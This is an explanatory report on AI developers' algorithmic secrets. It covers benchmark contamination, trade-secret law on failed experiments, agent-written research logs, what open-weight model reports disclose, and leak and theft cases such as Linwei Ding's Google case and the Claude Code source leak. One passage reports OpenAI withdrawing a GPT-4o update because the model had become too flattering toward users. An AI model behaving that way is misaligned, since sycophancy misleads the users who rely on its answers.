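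The answers to public tests also end up in training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in a public software project, was for some time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI, which had helped to create it, called for its retirement in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A developer using the benchmark to compare two strong models could not tell whether a difference in scores came from skill, memory or faulty checks.

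Private tests avoid much of this, but they also become less reliable with use. Each time a developer keeps the version with the best score, it selects partly for luck on that test. The Olmo 3 team therefore kept a few benchmarks out of its everyday decisions.

Predicting usefulness is harder still, even for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

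A rival that obtained OpenAI's current tests would benefit from such lessons without making the same mistakes. Knowing what OpenAI chose to measure would stay useful for longer than the test questions, which lose their value as soon as a model trains on them.

### Can a company own knowledge of what fails?

American trade secret law did not always protect information about failures. According to Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025), an influential 1939 summary of the law covered only information in active use. Most states have since adopted some form of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, whose commentary extended protection to negative know-how, the lawyers' term for information about what does not work.

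In *CardiAQ v. Neovasc*, CardiAQ won $70 million in a trade secret suit over several versions of its artificial heart valve, none of which had become the final product. It had hired Neovasc to help develop the valve under a confidentiality agreement, and Neovasc then developed its own. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. It held that the jury could reasonably find that CardiAQ was still using the secrets in its business, because its past discoveries about what worked and what did not continued to shape its design. CardiAQ also had unusually good evidence, because Neovasc had told its own shareholders that knowing what had and had not worked gave it an advantage.

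Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber over files that an engineer had taken. One of its eight claimed secrets was a technical approach that had not worked, and Waymo put the cost of learning this at $50 million, according to Courthouse News' *Worker Mobility & Trade Secrets Still at Odds After Waymo-Uber War*. In a pretrial order, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2018), Judge Alsup accepted that a company can use such a secret simply by avoiding fruitless technology. But he held that Waymo had preserved only claims based on use or disclosure, so it had to prove one or the other. The companies settled during the trial for $245 million in Uber stock, so no jury decided the question.

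It is difficult to prove that a rival used knowledge of failed experiments, because an experiment it skips leaves no trace in its product. IPWatchdog's *When Failure Becomes an Asset* (2017) suggests looking for a gap in the rival's records, such as an important engineering decision made with no recorded experiments soon after a competitor's employee arrived. A plaintiff usually needs a court order to see those records, and must first persuade a judge that its claim is plausible.

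A competitor's unusually fast progress can help show that it took trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a 2019 case over self-driving software in which an expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the defendant's capabilities in ten weeks. The court granted an injunction. This argument is weaker against a frontier AI developer, which frequently releases new capabilities and has the staff and chips to develop them on its own.

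A company also cannot easily object when a rival asks its former employees about their past work. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI for the second time. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Researchers could pass on a great deal of negative know-how in such conversations.

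Critics doubt that the law should protect knowledge of what does not work. Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting "What Not to Do" as a Negative Trade Secret* asks whether Thomas Edison's assistant would have had to repeat thousands of light-bulb experiments he knew would fail if he had joined a competitor. But the trade-secret expert James Pooley told Courthouse News that companies would spend less on research without this protection, because more than 90% of research money goes toward learning what does not work. He offered no data for that figure.

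### When AI agents write the logs

Ankura's *AI and Trade Secret Protection* argues that much negative know-how has no legal protection in practice because nobody wrote it down. A company has to describe a secret before it can claim it, so Ankura, which sells trade secret services, recommends keeping a written log of what engineers tried and rejected. The paper overstates the risk that describing the failures in court will teach them to the competitor, since parties can usually file such details under seal.

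AI agents now log failed experiments as part of their work. An agent edits the training code, starts a run, reads the result and decides what to try next. It can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long project it has to save notes to files. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small language model for about two days. By his account, it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also worked on a larger model and together cut its training time by about 11%. The agent's record included the hundreds of changes that did not help, which a human researcher might never have written down.

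Frontier developers say agents do a growing share of their research, but the figures are their own. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Neither company has published how many failed experiments its agents record, or how well its staff can search those records.

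If the logs are as complete as this way of working suggests, a departing researcher leaves with a smaller share of the company's knowledge, and a stolen database could contain far more than any one person remembers. The logs would also help in court, where a plaintiff could point to a dated record of each failure and an honest defendant could use its own logs to show that it had run the experiments itself.

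But machine-written records can be wrong. An agent may introduce a bug, see a poor result and log a good idea as a failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents worked on two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A rival with a stolen log would have to rerun some of the experiments to find out which failures were real, so the log would save it less work.

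## What do developers of open-weight models disclose and withhold?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it and examine its internals, but they cannot recover the training data, the RL tasks or the abandoned experiments from its weights.

Architecture is the hardest part of an open-weight model to hide. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did not disclose the number of active parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. About ten days later it published the weights, along with a configuration file that software needs to run them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) used that file to work out that K3 has 93 layers, uses 16 of 896 experts for each token and activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Any developer that releases working weights has to release this information too, so publishing an architecture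 is weak evidence that a developer wants to be open.

### Six releases compared

The table below compares reports on six open-weight models. "Described" means another developer could roughly reproduce the item from the published material. "Partly" means the developer gives totals, categories or a general account, and "withheld" means it gives a sentence or two at most. The Kimi K3 entries rely mainly on *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis that summarises Moonshot's 47-page report. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a pair of models from August 2025, and *Olmo 3* (2025) comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

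| | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) | Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Described | Described | Described | Described | Described | Described |
| Data sources and mixture | Partly | Partly | Partly | Withheld | Partly | Described |
| Hyperparameters | Described | Partly | Withheld | Withheld | Described | Described |
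| RL method | Partly | Partly | Partly | Withheld | RL not used | Described |
| RL environments and tasks | Withheld | Partly | Partly | Withheld | RL not used | Described |
| Infrastructure | Described | Described | Withheld | Partly | Described | Described |
| Failed experiments | Partly | Partly | Withheld | Withheld | Partly | Partly |

All six developers described their architecture, but only the Allen Institute fully described its data mixture or RL tasks, which fits the common expectation that developers publish architecture and withhold data and tasks. Disclosure of systems work varied. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta described their infrastructure at length, but Alibaba said little about its own, and OpenAI gave few details beyond the chips and software it used and the 2.1 million chip-hours it took to train the larger gpt-oss model.

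Some developers of open-weight models disclose hyperparameters, which closed developers guard closely. DeepSeek gives V4-Flash's main learning rate (2.7 × 10⁻⁴), warmup (2,000 steps) and largest batch (75.5 million tokens), and says it lengthened the training passages in stages from 4,000 tokens to a million. Alibaba's report says its researchers used scaling laws to predict the best learning rate and batch size for each model, but omits the predictions.

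### How the reports withhold data and tasks

DeepSeek pretrained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* lists mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories", but does not give their sources or proportions. DeepSeek also says it filtered out machine-generated and templated web pages and favoured scientific papers and technical reports among long documents. A rival would learn from this what kinds of data DeepSeek prefers, but would have to find the filter settings and mixture through its own experiments.

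The RL section has similar gaps. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of these teachers. The loss formula gives each teacher a weight, which DeepSeek says is "typically determined by the relative importance of the expert", but DeepSeek doesn't disclose the values. It describes the RL settings as "closely aligned with our prior research" and omits the number of tasks, their sources and the grading rules.

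DeepSeek disclosed more about R1's RL tasks than about V4's, though the demands of peer review may explain the difference better than a change of policy. It described the software in which V4's agents practise, which can run hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once, but did not say what the tasks were.

OpenAI withheld the most. Its model card for gpt-oss describes the pretraining data in one sentence, as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. The card states that post-training used methods similar to the unpublished ones used for o3. OpenAI disclosed what users need to run the models, but withheld most of what it also keeps secret about its closed models.

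### Exceptions to the pattern

The Allen Institute released the data mixtures for every stage of Olmo 3's training, the RL datasets, the code for cleaning data and training models, and the training logs. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, much smaller than a frontier model. But its release shows that a developer can publish a capable reasoning model with its whole recipe, and that developers who disclose less are choosing to withhold the rest.

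Several developers also disclosed failures, usually ones they had solved. V4's loss jumped repeatedly during training, and DeepSeek found that going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. It traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and made two repairs. The first was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This slowed training by about 20% while it was active, so the software switched it on only after a jump. The second was to limit certain numbers in the experts to a range of −10 to 10. DeepSeek credited that idea to OpenAI, whose released code for gpt-oss contains a similar limit. If DeepSeek found the idea there, it learned a useful technique from a release that came with almost no explanation.

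DeepSeek also published an unfavorable result. The pretrained version of V4-Pro scored 59.2% on BigCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 63.9% for the pretrained version of the older and smaller V3.2. DeepSeek did not explain the drop.

Moonshot explained why it abandoned the usual approach of building the part of K3 that processes images from a separately trained image model. According to Diogenes / Oratis, that approach made training less stable, and a version trained from scratch did equally well on tests. Mistral's 2025 paper on its reasoning model Magistral briefly describes ideas that did not work, such as partial rewards for programs that passed only some of the tests.

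The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi was unusually quick to explain a fault in its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It launched the model on 22 September 2026, and five days later it published a diagnosis of the fault, which made the model repeat the same tool call. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Xiaomi also gave the exact time when it replaced the faulty service. Nobody outside Xiaomi appears to have reproduced its measurements yet.

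### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 filed their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (34 indicators, 12 of them about how the company acquired data), the model itself, and how people use it.

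The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell after 2024 partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025.

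Developers of open models did better on average, though the average is misleading. From the published group averages, the five companies with open flagship models scored about 50 and the eight with closed ones about 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole gap:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM and AI21 Labs (open) | 81 |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (open) | 30 |
| All eight closed developers | About 35 |
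| Closed developers without Writer, which sells to businesses | About 29 |

The most influential open-weight developers were about as opaque as the closed ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* calls DeepSeek and Meta "quite opaque". The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before signing a contract.

The index is only a rough guide to algorithmic secrets. About two-thirds of its indicators concern the finished model and its use, such as usage policies or effects on the economy. A company like DeepSeek can publish an architecture in great detail and still lose points for not disclosing energy use. The scores are also getting old, since they cover DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3 and predate all the reports that developers published in 2026.

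### Why companies publish

Publishing helps to recruit and keep engineers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company loses nothing by publishing, and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He also argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, so a company's real advantage is its team. Technical reports also give staff public credit. *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) both end with long lists of contributors, which rivals can use to find people to recruit.

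Adoption is a commercial reason for openness. Moonshot worked with inference companies and open-source maintainers before releasing K3's weights, so that other firms could serve the model reliably. K3 topped a web development leaderboard within hours of launch, and demand was so heavy that Moonshot ran short of compute and had to stop taking new subscribers, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A closed developer would lose the customers it turned away, but some of Moonshot's will use K3 through other companies. Moonshot earns less from this than from subscriptions, but it spreads the company's reputation and makes its designs more common.

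When many developers use a design, they also improve it, and its inventor can adopt the improvements. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer that Moonshot had shown how to scale up, and Moonshot's K3 uses a variant of DeepSeek's latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Although the two companies compete, each has saved the other a good deal of experimenting, which is possible only while both publish.

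Governments also want national models. South Korea's science ministry supported the work described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) through the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project. The evidence for China is less direct. The Beijing Municipal Government promoted Moonshot's K3 on its website in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, which shows official approval but not that the city asked the company to publish anything.

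### Why some companies have closed up

Meta is the clearest case of a developer becoming less open. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could release its models without hurting its business because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He added that releasing them would bring outside improvements and keep Meta from depending on a rival's closed platform. Meta published the Llama 3 report the same month. For Llama 4, in April 2025, it published a blog post and model cards but no comparable report. It also previewed a model with about two trillion parameters without releasing the weights. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that more capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

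Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points in 2025, to about half its earlier level. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025. It filed its own report in 2025, so its low score reflects what it was willing to disclose. Mistral's score fell further, by 37 points, but some of that fall may come from not taking part. The researchers had to compile Mistral's report themselves, and companies that file their own tend to score considerably higher.

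Zuckerberg's stated reason was safety. Meta also had commercial and legal reasons, because training costs were rising quickly and the authors who sued it had relied on the list of sources in its first LLaMA paper. Nothing public shows how much each reason mattered. Meta still releases some weights. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest Llama 3. *AMIGO* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites the model's weights and documentation.

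Chinese developers became somewhat more guarded, though unevenly. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, in 2025. Moonshot released K3's weights under a new licence. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) calls it a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but Diogenes / Oratis, who checked the terms, describe it as a separate and more restrictive one. At the same time, Moonshot put six software projects, including its attention code and the platform on which K3's agents trained, under ordinary permissive licences. The difference makes commercial sense because a company that serves K3's weights competes with Moonshot's own service, while one that uses its software may improve it for everyone.

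### What a reader can reproduce

A skilled team could rebuild V4's architecture and training schedule from DeepSeek's report, but it would need its own data and RL tasks, and a lot of compute. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP at six FLOP per active parameter per token. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips when it trained V3, a single run with no mistakes would take about 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. Few outsiders would spend that to copy a model they can download for free, so most tests of a report cover one part of it.

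Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot uses in most of K3's layers, replaces the growing cache of earlier tokens with a summary of fixed size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares it with the method in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, using models with 5 billion to 15 billion parameters. Moonshot's method lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 points on a harder version of MMLU. The AliceAI team adopted it in three of every four layers, almost exactly the proportion Moonshot uses. This is better evidence than Moonshot's own benchmarks because the team had no stake in Moonshot's success, although it tested models far smaller than K3.

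The best-documented attempt to reproduce a whole training recipe is Open R1, which Hugging Face began in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had not published its training code or reasoning datasets, so Hugging Face planned three stages: reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then repeat the pure RL training that produced R1-Zero, and finally take a pretrained model through the full training sequence.

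Hugging Face's Open R1 project, an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's R1, announced in May 2025 that it had completed its first stage. The team had collected about 350,000 checked examples of reasoning in mathematics, code and science, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model that matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The released weights helped more than the paper at this stage, because the team could generate the missing examples by running R1. For the reinforcement learning stages, the team had to assemble the tasks and graders itself.

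Readers also cannot tell how much of a model's improvement comes from the published part. Moonshot claimed that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) attributes this to the new architecture. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists more causes, including two attention-related changes, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot released the architecture, much of the software, and the method for collecting the training data, but not the datasets. A team that copied everything public might get most of the 2.5-fold gain or only a small part, and would have to train its own models to find out.

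## Which secrets have leaked or been stolen?

The most complete public record of leaked or stolen AI secrets comes from a criminal case over Google's training infrastructure, because prosecutors had to describe the secrets and a jury had to decide whether they qualified as trade secrets. Information about the other known cases comes from legal complaints, company statements and press reports.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

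Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells, run efficiently in Google's data centres. Google also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), prosecutors sorted the secrets he took into seven categories:

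| Category | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols and detailed specifications for the four main parts of the TPU | Hardware |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Hardware |
| 3 | Design documents for the software that connects TPUs and assigns them work | Software |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | Hardware |
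| 5 | Design documents for the software that connects GPUs and assigns them work | Software |
| 6 | Specifications for a chip component on Google's network card, which moves data quickly between servers | Hardware |
| 7 | Design documents for the networking software that uses the card | Software |

All seven categories concern infrastructure. Ding's job also gave him access to information about Google's AI models, but none of the categories covers model architecture, training data or training methods. The three software categories best fit the definition of an algorithmic secret, because they describe ways of making thousands of chips work together. The hardware categories are more borderline.

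The software categories consist of design documents, so anyone who used them would still have had to write the programs. But a design is less tied to Google's internal systems than working code would be. A Chinese start-up would probably have gained most from categories 4 and 5, because it could buy or rent GPUs. To make full use of the TPU documents, it would have had to design and manufacture a similar chip.

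### How the files left Google

Prosecutors said Ding copied text from internal files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Google logged file transfers on its network, but prosecutors said this method helped him evade immediate detection.

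Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Beijing company called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a company himself, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing clusters of AI chips. In a document Ding circulated that November, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

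Google found out in stages:

- **2 December 2023:** Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed.
- **8 December:** He told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies, and did not mention the 1,000 earlier files.
- **26 December:** He resigned. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he had downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before, which would have been after he signed the statement.
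- **29 December:** Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.
- **6 January 2024:** The FBI searched his home, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google also reviewed camera footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work.

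Google took 19 months to discover the first upload. It had the logs the whole time, but searched them only after Ding had drawn attention to himself twice.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In February 2025 they replaced these with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. Economic espionage is the more serious crime, and prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

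On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets. Even by the prosecutors' count, then, most of the documents were confidential but not trade secrets. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

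Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the documents secret, as the law requires. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. Prosecutors had alleged that Google restricted the seven categories to staff whose jobs related to them. The verdict means the jury found Google's measures reasonable, but a company has little control over who copies its design documents if 160,000 people can read them.

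Ding's lawyers also said that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The theft charges required only that he took the secrets intending to benefit someone other than Google, so this was a weak defence, and the trial didn't settle whether the documents would have worked for a rival.

In June 2026 a judge denied Ding's request for a new trial, in which he claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria partly granted Ding's second motion, setting aside all seven espionage convictions but upholding the seven for theft (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*).

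Chhabria's reason was partly about timing. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that he would benefit the Chinese government. The indictment's main evidence of a government link came later. Ding circulated a presentation citing Chinese AI policy in November 2023, and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai that December. A Zhisuan memo about serving government agencies and universities is also from December, at least seven months after the last theft in the charges.

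### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500.

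The sentence was far below the maximum of ten years for each theft count but above the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria said did not reflect the seriousness of the crime. American sentencing guidelines give heavy weight to financial loss in theft cases, so a range that low probably means the court attributed little measurable loss to Ding. Prosecutors had cited a decade of work and millions of dollars in investment. The investment could have been large and the loss small, since a company can spend a great deal on a design and lose little when someone copies it but fails to build anything.

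At the hearing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". In his August ruling he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). Ding kept copying files for almost a year, but he seems to have had a poor plan for using them. His lawyers told the court that Zhisuan is defunct.

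On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. That date matters because the sanctions rest on a law enacted in early 2023, and Ding's uploads began in 2022. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that the measures may include freezing the companies' American assets and restricting their banking.

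MiraclePlus is well known in Chinese technology. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, built it out of the Chinese branch of the American start-up programme Y Combinator, and it has backed the AI inference company SiliconFlow. Prosecutors alleged that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital, but MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. Both accounts could be true if Ding signed the agreement but never received the money, though neither side has said this happened.

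China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Ding case is weak evidence against that claim, because it involves one small company with no known product based on Google's designs.

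The Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok chatbot. xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files in July 2025, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. It also alleged that he later admitted taking files and trying to hide it. In September 2025 a judge temporarily restricted Li's work for competitors.

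xAI sued OpenAI that same month. It claimed that several former employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Source code could contain several kinds of secret at once, such as the training method, the infrastructure and the serving software. The public accounts of the case do not show which parts of the code xAI meant.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version. Her main objection was that xAI hadn't linked the alleged thefts to OpenAI. A company isn't automatically responsible for what its new employees took from their old employer, so xAI had to allege facts showing, for example, that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or knowingly received the secrets.

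The second version focused on Li, particularly a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it too, on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets, or that he disclosed any in the presentation. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she also found xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again.

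The ruling that dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI leaves open whether former employees took the code. When a judge considers a motion to dismiss, she generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* quotes the judge as saying that xAI "failed to sufficiently allege a connection" between OpenAI and the alleged misappropriation. News reports said that xAI "failed to prove" its case, but the judge dismissed it before xAI had to prove anything.

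xAI's separate suit against Li turns on that question. The June ruling did not resolve it, and neither Reuters nor Engadget reported an outcome in that suit when they covered the ruling.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI used anything from xAI. It is also doubtful that Grok's code would have helped OpenAI much, because OpenAI had trained large models for years with its own software. OpenAI would probably have learned more from the choices recorded in the code, such as xAI's settings and training tasks, than from the code itself. A less experienced company would gain more from the software.

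### The publication of Claude Code's source

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code runs on customers' own computers, and Anthropic normally distributes it in a compressed form that is hard to read. One release also included a source map, a file that programmers use to trace errors in the compressed version back to the original code. Developers used this file to recover about 1,900 source files with roughly 512,000 lines of code, and copies spread online within hours.

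Anthropic told reporters that human error in packaging the release had caused the leak, that it was not a security breach, and that it had not exposed sensitive customer data or credentials. The leaked code would not have included Claude's weights, or the software or data that Anthropic used to train the model, because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers and the program on the customer's computer only sends it requests.

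The leak revealed how Anthropic gets useful work out of a finished model. Claude Code controls what text the model sees, which tools it can use, when it must ask the user's permission, and how overly long conversations are shortened. RAND's definition would count these methods as inference and deployment insights, so some of the code qualifies as an algorithmic secret.

Readers also found unreleased Anthropic features, including an agent that would keep working in the background. They reported a setting that added fake tool descriptions to some requests, apparently to spoil the data of companies that collect Claude's answers for distillation. That defence is less effective now that distillers know to look for it.

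Any rival could study these methods. Copyright still covers the code, and Anthropic sent takedown notices to GitHub, where many people had posted copies. Trade secret law would help less now that the code is public. The leak helped rivals less than the amount of code suggests, because they could already observe much of what Claude Code does by using it, and some of its instructions are specific to Claude's habits. The feature plans will also lose their value once Anthropic releases or drops the features.

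### The intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an outsider had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. According to two unnamed people, the intruder took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the intruder had not taken information about customers or partners. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the incident in 2024 and said the company had addressed it.

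The break-in is well established, but outsiders know little about what it exposed. Employees' discussions could include almost any kind of secret, from an idea about architecture to a remark that an experiment had failed. Such remarks rarely contain enough detail to reproduce a method, but a rival can learn from them which methods are worth trying. The intrusion happened around the time OpenAI released GPT-4, but nobody has publicly linked it to the anonymous accounts of the model's design that appeared that summer.

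The executives' belief about the intruder is also hard to check, because a company that does not call in investigators has only its own evidence about who was responsible, and a foreign intelligence service would try to look like a private individual.

### What contractors expose

Developers share part of their post-training recipes with the data companies that write examples and grade answers for them. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies, had kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents covered work for Google, Meta and xAI, and included manuals marked confidential. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing documents publicly.

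A rival could use such manuals to see which weaknesses a developer was trying to fix and how it wanted people to judge answers. The rival would not learn from them how the developer combined the resulting data with other training, or how much the data helped. Business Insider showed that the documents were accessible, but not that a competitor read them.

### Patterns by kind of secret and route

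| Developer affected | Kind of secret | Route | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Infrastructure designs | Employee copying files | Jury found theft, and appeals are pending. No known use by a rival |
| xAI | Source code related to Grok | Employees leaving for a rival | Allegation only. Judge dismissed the claims against OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Product code, inference methods, feature plans | Packaging error | Anthropic confirmed it |
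| OpenAI | Staff discussions of its technology | Outside intruder | OpenAI acknowledged it. Contents and use unknown |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Instructions for post-training data | Contractor's public documents | Press found the files. Use unknown |

Most of the leaked or stolen material was documents or code. It included infrastructure and product software partly because companies have to write these down and give many people access to them. It included post-training instructions because developers send them to other companies. No case is known to have exposed a complete pretraining mixture, a set of fitted scaling constants or a log of failed experiments, although the OpenAI forum could have contained parts of any of these.

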